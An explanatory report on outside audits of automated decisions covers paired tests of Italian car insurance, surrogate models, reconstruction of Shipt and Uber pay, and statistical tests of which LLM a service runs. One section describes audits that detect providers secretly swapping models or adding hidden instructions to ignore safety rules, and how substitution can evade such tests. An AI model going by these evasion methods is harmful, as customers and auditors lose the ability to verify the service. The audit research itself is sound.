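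Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, ran a large test of this kind on a popular price comparison website. The website's form had fields for gender and country of birth. EU law forbids insurers to use gender directly to set premiums, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator asked companies to stop using country of birth.

The researchers combined two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two mileages and six claims histories. They excluded 18-year-olds with powerful cars, which Italian law doesn't allow them to drive, and this left 2,160 profiles. Over 17 days in July 2020 they collected 19,608 quotes from nine insurers. They ran the twelve combinations of gender and birthplace as a block, one after another in random order with everything else fixed, so that a price change during the month was unlikely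 to affect only one profile in a pair. They then repeated the first query of the block as a control, but because of a design flaw they did so for only 71 of the 180 blocks.

*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries and some different birthplaces. The table shows the median extra price compared with the price for an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

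| Birthplace | Year | Cheapest quote | Average of five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 2020 | €10 | €7 |
| Naples | 2020 | €27 | €53 |
| Romania | 2020 | €17 | €39 |
| Ghana | 2020 | €57 | €84 |
| Laos | 2020 | €56 | €78 |
| Rome | 2024 | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | 2024 | €29 | €113 |
| Morocco | 2024 | €125 | €252 |
| China | 2024 | €103 | €128 |

The 2024 audit shows that birthplace still affected prices. Random variation can't account for this, because the two prices were within €5 of each other in 98% of the control pairs but in none of the pairs comparing Morocco with Milan as birthplaces. The larger figures for 2024 don't show that the surcharges grew, because the two audits used different profiles.

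The effect of gender was harder to detect in 2020. The median difference was zero, but only 39% of the gender pairs were within €5 on the five cheapest quotes, compared with 89% of the controls. Some women got much higher quotes than the matching men and others got much lower ones, so an audit that compared only averages would have missed these differences. They arose partly because the website did not show every insurer to every driver. In 84% of the pairs where the man's cheapest quote was furthest below the woman's, the insurer that offered it did not appear in her results.

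To check whether the website caused the surcharges, Fabris and colleagues collected 288 quotes directly from one insurer in December 2020. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos paid a median of €213 more than those born in Milan, and in one pair in twenty the gap was €1,116 or more. The invented drivers had arrived in Italy two years before getting their licences, so these prices could not be explained by where they learned to drive, which a company had earlier said birthplace stood in for.

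Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy at the time, far too few for an insurer to estimate their risk. Fabris and colleagues think the surcharge plausibly came from a subjective, perhaps inadvertent, choice. On the insurer's own website, Ghana and Laos match on every summary figure the researchers report, which would fit a tariff that groups many foreign countries together. A learned model given the countries already grouped would produce the same pattern. The audit is strong evidence that birthplace affected the price, but it doesn't show whether the insurer used a table or a model.

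*Pricing risk* (Byrne, 2024), an Irish audit that collected nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers for drivers in 20 places, found a different pattern. Men and women got similar quotes, and so did people in the same place whose names suggested different ethnicities. But quotes were higher in areas with more ethnic diversity, deprivation and crime. Drivers in expensive areas also paid disproportionately more for a past claim or penalty points. If that means they paid more in euros, a tariff that multiplies its factors would produce the same result, because a 20% surcharge adds €100 to a premium of €500 and €200 to one of €1,000. The finding would indicate an interaction only if the percentage surcharge also differed between areas.

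### Indirect influence

The Irish result shows a weakness of paired testing. Changing only the name detects direct use of the name, but the area may carry much of the same information. *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a housing lender that ignores race but uses the zip code, which is closely linked to race in a segregated city. Changing the applicant's race on the form would have no effect, even though race influences the outcome through the zip code.

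One method tests the influence of a trait by altering the other inputs in a set of cases, as little as possible, until nobody could predict the trait from them. For a numerical input such as income, it assigns the same value to people who rank equally within their own trait groups. It then runs the altered cases through the system and counts how many answers change or become wrong.

Suppose three applicants from one district earn 20,000, 24,000 and 28,000, and three from another earn 28,000, 32,000 and 36,000. The method moves both groups to 24,000, 28,000 and 32,000, so income no longer predicts district. If the lender refuses everyone below 30,000, the top earner in the poorer district goes from refused to approved, and the middle earner in the richer one from approved to refused. Two of the six decisions have changed, so district indirectly influenced them. This lender uses a plain written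 rule, so indirect influence is not a sign of a learned model.

Adler and colleagues checked the method on 6,000 artificial cases with three interchangeable inputs. A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was the negative of A. A decision tree trained on these cases used only A, so an older method that measures direct influence gave B and C no importance. With the new method, removing any of the three cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The new method can therefore show that information matters, but not which input the system uses. The result also depends on the set of cases, since zip code predicts race much less well in an integrated city. The method also requires a realistic set of cases and permission to run them all, which few outside auditors have.

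### Practical limits

This kind of probing takes many more queries when the system gives only yes-or-no answers. Tramèr and colleagues could copy a logistic regression with 41 queries on average when a service revealed exact probabilities, but needed about 2,050 when it gave only the final label. Even with detailed outputs, reconstructing one small decision tree for German credit data took between 1,150 and 1,722 queries. They did not test boosted trees or other combinations of many models, but suspected that these would be harder to copy.

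No lender will let a member of the public submit a thousand applications. The six cut-offs in the worked example would take 66 queries, plus twelve to check both ends of each range. A tester limited to ten queries could make one coarse sweep and use the rest on pairs close to the cut-off. The operator's refusal may also include a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have qualified with an income of 32,200", which saves her a whole search. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes several methods that use such explanations to reconstruct a model.

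Operators may also notice the test. Benoit Rottembourg, of the French research institute Inria, wants audit queries to be few, representative and hard to recognise as fictitious, because a platform that detects them could adapt its answers. Fabris and colleagues limited their daily queries to avoid disrupting the comparison website. By 2024 the website was blocking automated collection even though Rondina and colleagues rotated their internet addresses, so they entered some queries by hand and dropped several of the original values.

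Submitting several full credit applications close together can lower the applicant's score, so eligibility checks are again the better place to test. But a check may use a simpler system than the final decision does, in which case the results apply only to the check.

Anonymous quote forms generally carry less legal risk than real applications, though a website's terms may still forbid invented profiles or automated queries. Byrne notes that Britain's competition authority has suggested mystery shopping to investigate harm from algorithms. Knowingly giving false details on a signed loan application or benefit claim, however, can be a crime, even if the tester never intends to take the money. If staff review the cases by hand, fictitious ones also take time away from real claimants. The tester can still vary details she is free to choose, such as the amount and length of the loan, or recruit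 pairs of volunteers whose true circumstances differ in only a few respects. These pairs never match perfectly, so she will need more of them.

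## How can a language model behind a form be recognised?

Unlike a scorecard or a set of decision trees, an LLM can read free text. Many forms have a box for it, where people claiming benefits describe how a condition affects their daily life, or loan applicants add anything else the lender should know. A rule-based system ignores the box or, at most, searches it for listed words. An LLM processes the whole text, so spelling, tone or sentence order can affect the result even if they are not among the criteria.

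An applicant can test for this without making false statements, because she may word true facts however she likes. But if the form has no free-text field and accepts no documents, she has almost nothing to reword.

### The same facts in other words

The invented loan applicant might write "I missed one card payment in March because I was in hospital" in one version and "was in hospital in march so one card payment didnt go out" in another. She submits the first version repeatedly as a control, then alternates between the two. She can also reorder the sentences or write in another language. If rewording changes the result more often than repetition does, the decision process is using the text.

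In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind on complaints about US financial firms. Two LLMs each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, education levels and social classes, and were told to keep every fact. These LLMs and a third model, which returns a probability for each outcome, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Average differences between the groups of styles were at most half a percentage point, partly because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

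GPT-4o-mini, one of the LLMs, made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time. A tester who tried one pair of versions for each of many ordinary complaints would need 78 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. But about 85% of the complaints got the same decision in all 36 styles, so every disagreement came from the other 15%. Among those, two versions disagreed about 26% of the time, so ten pairs would be enough. Borderline cases are therefore the best ones to test, as they are with plain repetition.

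Some of these disagreements would have occurred without any rewording, since GPT-4o-mini chose a different outcome for 2.8% of identical texts when Priest reran them. Rewriting can also change the facts by accident. Two other LLMs checked a sample of the rewrites, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of them, the other in 11.7%. Among the rewrites that neither flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still disagreed 94% as often. A tester can check for such changes by asking someone else to list the facts in both versions before she submits them.

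Wording affects loan decisions too. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications in paired versions. A formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two of the models, and signs of good English raised them by 2 to 5 points in three. An outsider with a handful of ordinary applications would be unlikely to detect effects this small.

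Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself indicate an LLM. Human readers react to tone and spelling, and a keyword filter, which searches text for listed words, may change its result when one word is missing. Trying different changes to the wording helps to distinguish an LLM from a person or a filter.

| Change to the text | Keyword filter | Human reader | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In hospital" becomes "on a ward" | Result can change if "hospital" is a listed word | Rarely matters | Occasionally matters, mostly in borderline cases |
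| Same sentences, new order | No effect | Rarely matters | Occasionally matters |
| Another language | Finds none of its words | Delay, or a request for a translation | Prompt answer, perhaps a different one |
| Three times the length, same facts | No visible delay | Minutes longer | Seconds longer at most |

These are expectations, and an operator can blur them, for example by employing bilingual staff or running translation software before a keyword filter.

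The delays in the last row need careful interpretation. An LLM reads much faster than it writes, so the delay depends mostly on the length of its output. At 100 tokens a second, a one-word decision is almost instant and a 400-token letter takes four seconds. The tester should alternate short and long statements so that busy periods affect both equally. Even then, a virus scan or a document converter could add the same few seconds, and the test doesn't work if the operator releases all decisions overnight.

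### Comparing letters of refusal

The tester can learn more from letters than from decisions. She can look for invented facts, such as a second missed payment that appears nowhere in her file, and for reasons that change even though the facts are the same.

Arcuschin and colleagues give an example of shifting reasons. They showed an LLM two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The LLM rejected one, and its explanation called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, with an explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. These explanations came from the model's written reasoning, not from letters to customers, but a letter written by an LLM could contain the same kind of contradiction.

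*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compares the reasons LLMs gave for refusing real US mortgage applications with the reasons the lenders had recorded. It divides the number of shared reasons by the number of different reasons cited by either side. If the lender cited two and the model three, with one in common, the score would be 1/4. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. When the researchers changed the neighbourhood from mostly White to minority, the models added reasons, most of which the lender had not cited for that applicant.

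Odd reasons can also arise without a language model. Two staff members may pick different entries from the same drop-down list. If an applicant falls almost equally short on two characteristics of a scorecard, a tiny change can switch which one is given as the main reason. A missed payment that looks invented may come from somebody else's credit file. An operator may also decide by a written rule and use an LLM only to draft the letter, so even proof that an LLM wrote the text would not show what made the decision.

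### Does this text come from model M?

When a service returns enough text, an auditor can test whether a particular LLM wrote it. The null hypothesis is "the text comes from model M", which means that for every prompt the service gives each possible response with the same probability as M. The auditor collects responses from the service and from a trusted copy of M, measures how far they differ, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If this would happen less than, for example, 5% of the time, she rejects the hypothesis. Failing to reject it doesn't prove that M is in use, because she may have collected too few responses to detect a difference.

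Most of this research is for customers who pay for one model and suspect they are getting a cheaper one. An early exception is *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for model owners to detect unlicensed use of their LLM in another party's application. The method uses the model's weights to construct prompts that make it give a preset answer, while other models answer arbitrarily. *TRAP* reports detecting the target more than 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate under 0.2%, even after a single exchange.

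In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use ordinary user questions, which a provider can't easily recognise as a test. For each of 100 prompts, they take one response from the service and 100 from their own copy of M. To score a response, they find each token's position in M's ranking of likely next tokens and average the logarithms of those positions. A service response that scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference responses has a rank of 0.37. If the service runs M, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so bunching is evidence that it doesn't.

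Researchers measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a substituted model, as the share of requests sent to the substitute rose from 0 to 100%. Averaged over that range, power was 0.39 to 0.64 when the substitute was a heavily compressed version of the same model, but only 0.05 to 0.13 with milder compression. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were easier to detect, with power of 0.86 to 0.90. An older test that compares strings of characters flagged one commercial service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each response.

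In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a dishonest provider could escape detection. Text classifiers, which earlier work had found about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, scored between 49% and 52% on a model and its compressed version, no better than chance. The string-comparison test became useless when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the compressed version. Exact comparison failed even with honest services, because commercial services with random sampling switched off never exactly reproduced a local copy's output across 100 prompts.

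Honest providers also run the same model with different settings and standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests against 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of one. It measures how surprising each response is under M, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain extreme. With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on all 26 honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the responses, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The rank-based test, recalibrated in the same way, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the two main trials with short responses. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate of the *API-TAIL* test never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests.

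Their method requires the model's weights, which rules out most commercial LLMs. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only a trusted service that runs the same model. They audit relays, companies that resell access to other firms' LLMs, with five multiple-choice prompts such as picking a number or a colour. They send each prompt 50 times and compare the frequencies of the answers with those in 1,000 stored responses per prompt. The study covered 16 models and all 240 ways of substituting one for another. For the four models they examined in detail, these 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. However, changing the instructions can make the test reject the genuine model. For one of the four, asking for lower-case answers or a particular data format did so in at least 99% of audits.

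An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular model can instead compare the answers with those of many known models. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) recorded how often 94 models gave each answer to requests such as "Name a sound". Forty one-word answers then identified the right model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. Adding a short instruction, such as one that gave the model a name and persona, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. In a check of 96 commercial services, 92 matched the model they advertised, and one sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4.

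### Services that only accept or refuse

All these methods identify which LLM is answering, on the assumption that one is. Someone testing a benefits portal usually wants to know whether there is an LLM, and the portal may return only "approved" or "refused". Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the portal approves a type of case 95% of the time, each answer carries about 0.29 bits on average.

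One bit per query can be enough to check a model's identity, given enough queries. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, animals and coin flips. The answers to a typical question carried only 1.0 bit, yet with about 120 answers, false alarms and misses were both at 10.6%. But Bruckner could choose questions with no right answer, where the replies depend on each model's habits. A portal accepts only cases, and its criteria push every competent decision-maker towards the same result. An LLM, a written rule and a clerk would all refuse a claimant who is plainly ineligible.

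A suitable reference copy is also hard to get, because the auditor would need the right model together with the operator's private instructions. One service openly adds its own instructions, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of those with long ones. Zhu and colleagues cite work that identifies LLMs from the intervals between tokens, but a portal that shows only a finished page hides these intervals.

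The general approach to testing still applies to forms. An auditor can test the null hypothesis that rewording has no effect on the outcome, fixing the number of cases and the threshold in advance and resubmitting unchanged cases as a control. If the portal issues letters, she can also compare their text with that of candidate models, though this would identify only the model that wrote the letters.

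An auditor could also build several dozen mock portals, some with LLMs and others with rules or keyword filters, and look for test cases that separate the two kinds. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, infer a hidden property of a system by comparing its responses with those of systems whose properties they know. In one trial they trained 100 variants of a small LLM, half of them on data that included politics, and used the variants' answers to train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. Questions about politics separated the groups much better than unrelated ones. In the simplest case, if a share ρ of the possible questions carries no information about the property, the chance that m random questions all miss it is ρ^m. With ρ at 80% and 20 questions, that is about 1%. They worked with text responses, so it is uncertain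 how well the method would work on a portal that returns only yes or no.

None of these studies tried to find out whether an accept-or-refuse service contained an LLM. The studies by Priest and by Arcuschin and colleagues came closest, but the researchers already knew that the systems they tested were AI models. Neither study measured how often human caseworkers change their decisions when the same facts are worded differently. Without that figure, an outsider who sees a decision change can't say how strongly the change points to an LLM rather than a person.

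## What can be reconstructed from past decisions?

Delivery workers can't test the app that sets their pay by sending it invented orders, but it has already priced thousands of real ones, and the workers often have records of the results. An analyst can pool these records, calculate what the published rule would have paid for each order, and study the differences.

### Checking receipts against a formula

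Shipt, a US grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. A $100 order paid $5 + $7.50 = $12.50 before tips. The table shows what four invented orders might pay in three situations.

| Order value | Formula holds | Same formula, new numbers | Other inputs enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $9.10 |
| $100 | $12.50 | $11.00 | $10.20 |
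| $100 | $12.50 | $11.00 | $14.60 |
| $180 | $18.50 | $15.00 | $16.30 |

If the formula holds, actual pay matches calculated pay to within a cent, allowing for rounding. If Shipt has changed only the numbers in the formula, pay plotted against order value is still a straight line, and the analyst can solve for the new numbers. In the third column, an extra $80 of goods adds $4, so the commission is 5%. A $100 order pays $11, so the base is $6. The $40 order confirms this, since $6 + $2 = $8. That order also paid $8 under the old formula, so an analyst with only that receipt would have thought nothing had changed.

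In the last column, two orders of the same value pay different amounts. A fixed base plus a percentage of order value can't produce that, so something other than order value affects pay. If the cause is simple, such as a $2 supplement on Sundays, the points form two parallel lines. If the points scatter with no visible pattern, pay may depend on many inputs, or on inputs missing from the receipts.

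*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) reproduces five real receipts from August and September 2020. Three match Shipt's old formula to the cent, including an order of $170.03 that paid $17.75. The other two paid less than the formula predicts: an order of $187.55 paid $14.00, which is $5.07 too little, and one of $317.30 paid $25.52, which is $3.28 too little. To fit both of these orders, the same kind of formula would need a commission of 8.9% and a base of minus $2.65, so Shipt had probably done more than change the base and the commission rate.

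### The Shipt Calculator

In early 2020 Shipt began moving workers to a new pay system, which they called V2. It said the system would reflect the effort an order took, using variables such as order value, miles driven and shopping time. Marketplace's *An algorithm determines gig workers’ pay* (2020) also mentions traffic and how busy a store is. Shipt did not publish a formula that would let workers check their pay.

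Some workers began collecting screenshots of their pay histories, and organisers typed the figures into a spreadsheet by hand. Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, then worked with them and the labour group Coworker.org to build the Shipt Calculator, which automated this work by text message. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software read the figures, calculated what the old formula would have paid, and labelled every order that didn't match as V2. After sending at least ten orders, a worker could text PAY to learn how many were priced by V2 and what she would have earned without it. The organisers preferred text messages to a website because many workers didn't own a computer.

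Published accounts of the project give different sample sizes. The campaign report, Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), counts 6,503 data points from 213 workers. Calacci and Pentland's later paper begins with 5,684 orders from 201 workers and analyses 5,271 orders from 140 of them. Calacci, in *Bargaining with the algorithm*, counts 94 workers and 3,475 submissions since August 20, 2020. He may have started from that date because a version of the tool that fixed all major bugs came out that day, according to the tool's page, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0*.

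The drop from 201 workers to 140 comes from data cleaning. The software sometimes lost a digit and read $16 as $6, which would make an order paid under the old formula look like a pay cut. The researchers therefore kept only orders whose base pay and tip added up to the recorded total. They also removed unusually large orders and payouts, and workers with fewer than ten orders. The campaign's higher count probably covers everything collected, perhaps including receipts that organisers typed in before the tool existed.

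All three versions of the analysis found that about 41% of workers earned less under V2 than the old formula would have paid them for the same orders. In the 2020 analysis, these workers lost an average of 11% per order. But average pay across all workers rose, by $0.57 per order in the 2022 paper. Shipt had said that average base pay was "consistent overall, and slightly higher in some markets". It also said pay had remained stable through the transition, according to Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants*. The data are compatible with the statement about averages, because average pay can rise even when about two in five workers are paid less.

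Recalculating the payment for each order is more reliable than comparing average payments under V2 and the old formula. V2 orders paid $13.58 on average and old-formula orders paid $12.36, but customers might have placed larger orders later in the year. Recalculation avoids this problem because it compares two payments for the same basket.

Workers who lost money under V2 tended to lose it every week. Coworker.org argued that random errors in Shipt's estimates of effort would have spread the losses evenly across all workers. That is a good argument against random error, but a system that measured effort correctly could also produce steady losses for people who usually had short drives and easy orders. The Calculator could not test this explanation because the screenshots showed neither miles nor shopping time.

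### Uber's commission before and after 2023

Uber drivers in Britain could once check their pay in a similar way. Uber took a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. At the 25% rate, a £20 fare left the driver with £15. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole UK by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Uber also removed the fare from drivers' weekly statements, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

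Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, recovered the fares through subject access requests, which people have a legal right to make under British and European data protection law. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes these requests for gig workers. The study covers 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers know of only one earlier audit of an algorithm that used such requests on a large scale, a German campaign on credit scoring called OpenSCHUFA.

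Uber's reply to a driver typically contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of its systems. No trip number linked payments to journeys, so the researchers matched them by time. They also checked their interpretation of the columns with drivers. In the older records, the commission was always 20% or 25%, as Uber had advertised.

In February 2022 a column called "original fare" stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and the commission entries disappeared. This coincided with changes Uber made after the UK Supreme Court ruled that its drivers were workers. A year later the column showed the passenger's fare again. The researchers left that year out of their commission analysis. Anyone who assumed the column still showed the passenger's fare would have calculated meaningless commission rates for that year and might have reported a change in the pay rule.

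After dynamic pricing began, drivers often received only 50% to 60% of the fare, and sometimes less than half. On other trips, the driver's pay exceeded the fare. The driver's average share remained 75%, which supports Uber's statement that its own average share was stable, but the driver's median share fell to 71%.

Uber could still earn more because it took larger shares of expensive trips. Suppose a driver receives £9 from a £10 fare and £24 from a £40 fare. Her shares are 90% and 60%, which average 75%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Under the old commission it would have kept £12.50. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's surplus per hour on trips (its revenue minus the driver's pay) rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

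Drivers' average hourly pay, including waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Uber replied that it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false" (BBC, *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). The BBC says Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while the University of Oxford's *Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) calls it a collaboration. A related group, Worker Info Exchange International, has since taken Uber to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*).

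### Does last year's pattern predict this year's pay?

Drivers had complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues fitted a linear regression to one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day. They then used it to predict pay in another year and measured its success with R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

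R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the year's average pay for every trip. Worse predictions give a negative R-squared, with no lower limit. Suppose three trips pay £8, £10 and £12. Their average is £10, and the squared differences from it total 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Predictions of £9, £10 and £11 have squared errors totalling 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so R-squared is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Predictions of £20, £22 and £24 are each £12 too high, so their squared errors total 432 and R-squared is 1 − 432/8 = −53, although they put the trips in the right order and get the gaps between them right.

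| Trained on | Tested on | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.0 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 0.86 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2020 | −0.05 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The regression trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well, but the one trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023. A regression trained and tested within 2023 scored 0.86, the same as one trained and tested within 2022. Pay in 2023 therefore still followed a pattern that a simple model could learn, but the 2022 pattern no longer held. Binns and colleagues accept that drivers may gradually learn the new pattern too, if it stays the same for long enough.

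A smaller break appears in 2020, which the researchers connect with the pandemic. Another possible reason is that in 2020 Uber began replacing payment by time and distance with prices fixed in advance, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the page where drivers can join the court case. The 2023 break is more convincing because it remained when the researchers trained on all earlier years together (R-squared of −3.1), while the 2020 break vanished (0.83).

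The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. A regression trained on 2017 predicted 2023 with a score of 0.79, so dynamic pricing did not make all the old patterns useless. The −54 may have arisen because a regression with so many variables gave a large weight to one that hardly varied in the training year, and its predictions went badly wrong when that variable later changed. The −54 is therefore evidence that something changed between 2022 and 2023, but a poor measure of how unpredictable pay became for drivers.

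The test also doesn't show that dynamic pricing caused the break. Binns and colleagues attribute the varying commission directly to the new system, because a fixed percentage can't vary. They don't make the same claim about pay, waiting time or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and the drivers' behaviour changed over the same period.

### Imitating a system from its records

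Shipt and Uber had both published a rule that analysts could check. If an operator has never published one, an analyst can train a surrogate model to imitate the system from its recorded inputs and results, and then study the surrogate. In an early example, *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues did this without submitting any cases to the system.

An analyst can train two models on the same records. One predicts the score that the system gave each person, and the other predicts what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Each model adds up a separate curve for each input, and can include terms for pairs of inputs, so the analyst can compare the two models curve by curve. If the system's risk scores rise with age but actual defaults do not, the system rates older borrowers as riskier than the records justify.

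Tan and colleagues first checked whether the method could recover a rule they already knew. They took 126,457 records of police stops in New York, each with 40 inputs, and scored them with a simple rule for the risk that the person had a weapon. The rule gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a weight of zero.

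They then used arrest data from Chicago, where the police had said which eight of 16 inputs their risk score used. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The model of actual outcomes did give weight to the unused inputs, so those inputs contained useful information that the police score ignored. An outside auditor can use this check to support or contradict an operator's list of criteria from past records alone.

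The method worked less well on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained fewer than 7,000 usable records from a Florida county. Tan and colleagues tried a linear model, separate curves and a random forest, and each had a typical error of at least two points on a ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of records was probably not the main problem.

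To check whether the records lacked an important input, they compared the errors of the two models. Suppose a lender's score takes savings into account, but the records don't include them. For applicants with large savings, the surrogate will predict a worse score than the lender gave, and the outcome model will predict more defaults than occurred. Both models therefore make their largest errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, which is weak but statistically clear and suggests that the records lacked something the score used. For the other three scores they studied, the correlation was close to zero.

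This test can detect a missing input only if that input helps predict the outcome. If a company assigned customers to price groups at random, the group would affect the price but predict nothing about the customer, so the errors would not be correlated.

### Inputs that the records leave out

Records sometimes contain near-identical cases that an analyst can compare. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes an analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who studied the trip histories of three US drivers. He compared 100 trips that one driver made in the same vehicle along the same 60-mile route. The insurance and operating costs that Uber reported for these trips ranged from $13.75 to $50.00. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay explained the differences, while the day, time and type of service did not. Costs were highest when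 the fare was high and the pay was low.

Sellers concludes that the algorithm is pricing workers, not risk. But if Uber calculates part of the reported cost from what is left of the fare after paying the driver, subtraction alone would produce this pattern. Uber disputes Sherman's figures for its overall share. According to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, Uber says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025.

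Operators can also object that similar cases differ in ways outsiders can't see, as Uber did in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026). The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) quotes Uber as saying that its upfront fares depend partly on real-time demand at the destination. A driver's trip history may not include that information, so the objection is hard to refute from the driver's records.

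Subject access requests can help reconstruct past decisions because they produce data from the operator's own systems, including columns that never appear in the app. But the operator decides what to record and what each column means. Calacci and Pentland note that in a 2021 court case, Uber raised passengers' privacy as a reason drivers might not receive full location histories. Brahim Ben Ali, a former Uber driver in France, told Swissinfo in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that the company refused his requests or met them only in part. Binns and colleagues report that getting answers often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

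### Volunteers and their privacy

If a company says it pays everyone $5 plus 7.5%, one verified receipt that doesn't match disproves the claim, no matter who sent it. But an estimate such as the 41% depends on who took part. Organisers recruited Shipt workers through online forums and word of mouth for a campaign about the new system, so people who had lost money were probably more likely to join. Even a random sample of 140 of Shipt's roughly 200,000 workers would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

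The Uber study has the same weakness. It covered 258 of about 100,000 drivers in the UK. The volunteers had a similar mix of men and women to the wider workforce but were somewhat younger, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that people who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may already have had problems with Uber.

Pay records also leave out the offers that workers turned down. Shipt shows workers a pay range before they accept an order. If workers refused the worst-paid V2 orders, the pay records would make V2 look more generous than it was.

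Pooled records can expose the people who contribute them. A Shipt worker's screenshots may reveal her entire income, and an Uber driver's files can cover nearly ten years of trips. The Calculator compared a worker's pay with the local average only if at least ten others had registered in her area. For the Uber study, Worker Info Exchange did the initial processing on a dedicated laptop in its own office, and the researchers received files that had coded driver numbers but no names or email addresses. They also took legal advice and planned for possible retaliation against drivers.

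### What a broken formula shows

When many verified records no longer match a published formula, an analyst can be confident that the operator isn't applying it to those cases, but it is much harder to establish what replaced it. Shipt could have produced the same receipts with a longer written formula that paid fixed amounts per mile and per minute, because the screenshots don't show distance or time. A linear regression accounts for 86% of the variation in Uber drivers' pay in 2023, which is equally consistent with a detailed rate card and a learned model.

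Uber's own statements are better evidence of a learned model. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors that Uber had moved from flat rates for time and distance to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver", and that it was matching trips to drivers by their preferences and patterns of behaviour. Estimating a price for each trip from drivers' past behaviour is a typical use of a learned model, although a company could do some of this pricing and matching with written rules.

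## How much can outside testing prove?

Pay records can disprove a published formula without revealing what replaced it. A tester faces the same problem even if she can submit any case as often as she likes.

### Why queries cannot reveal origin

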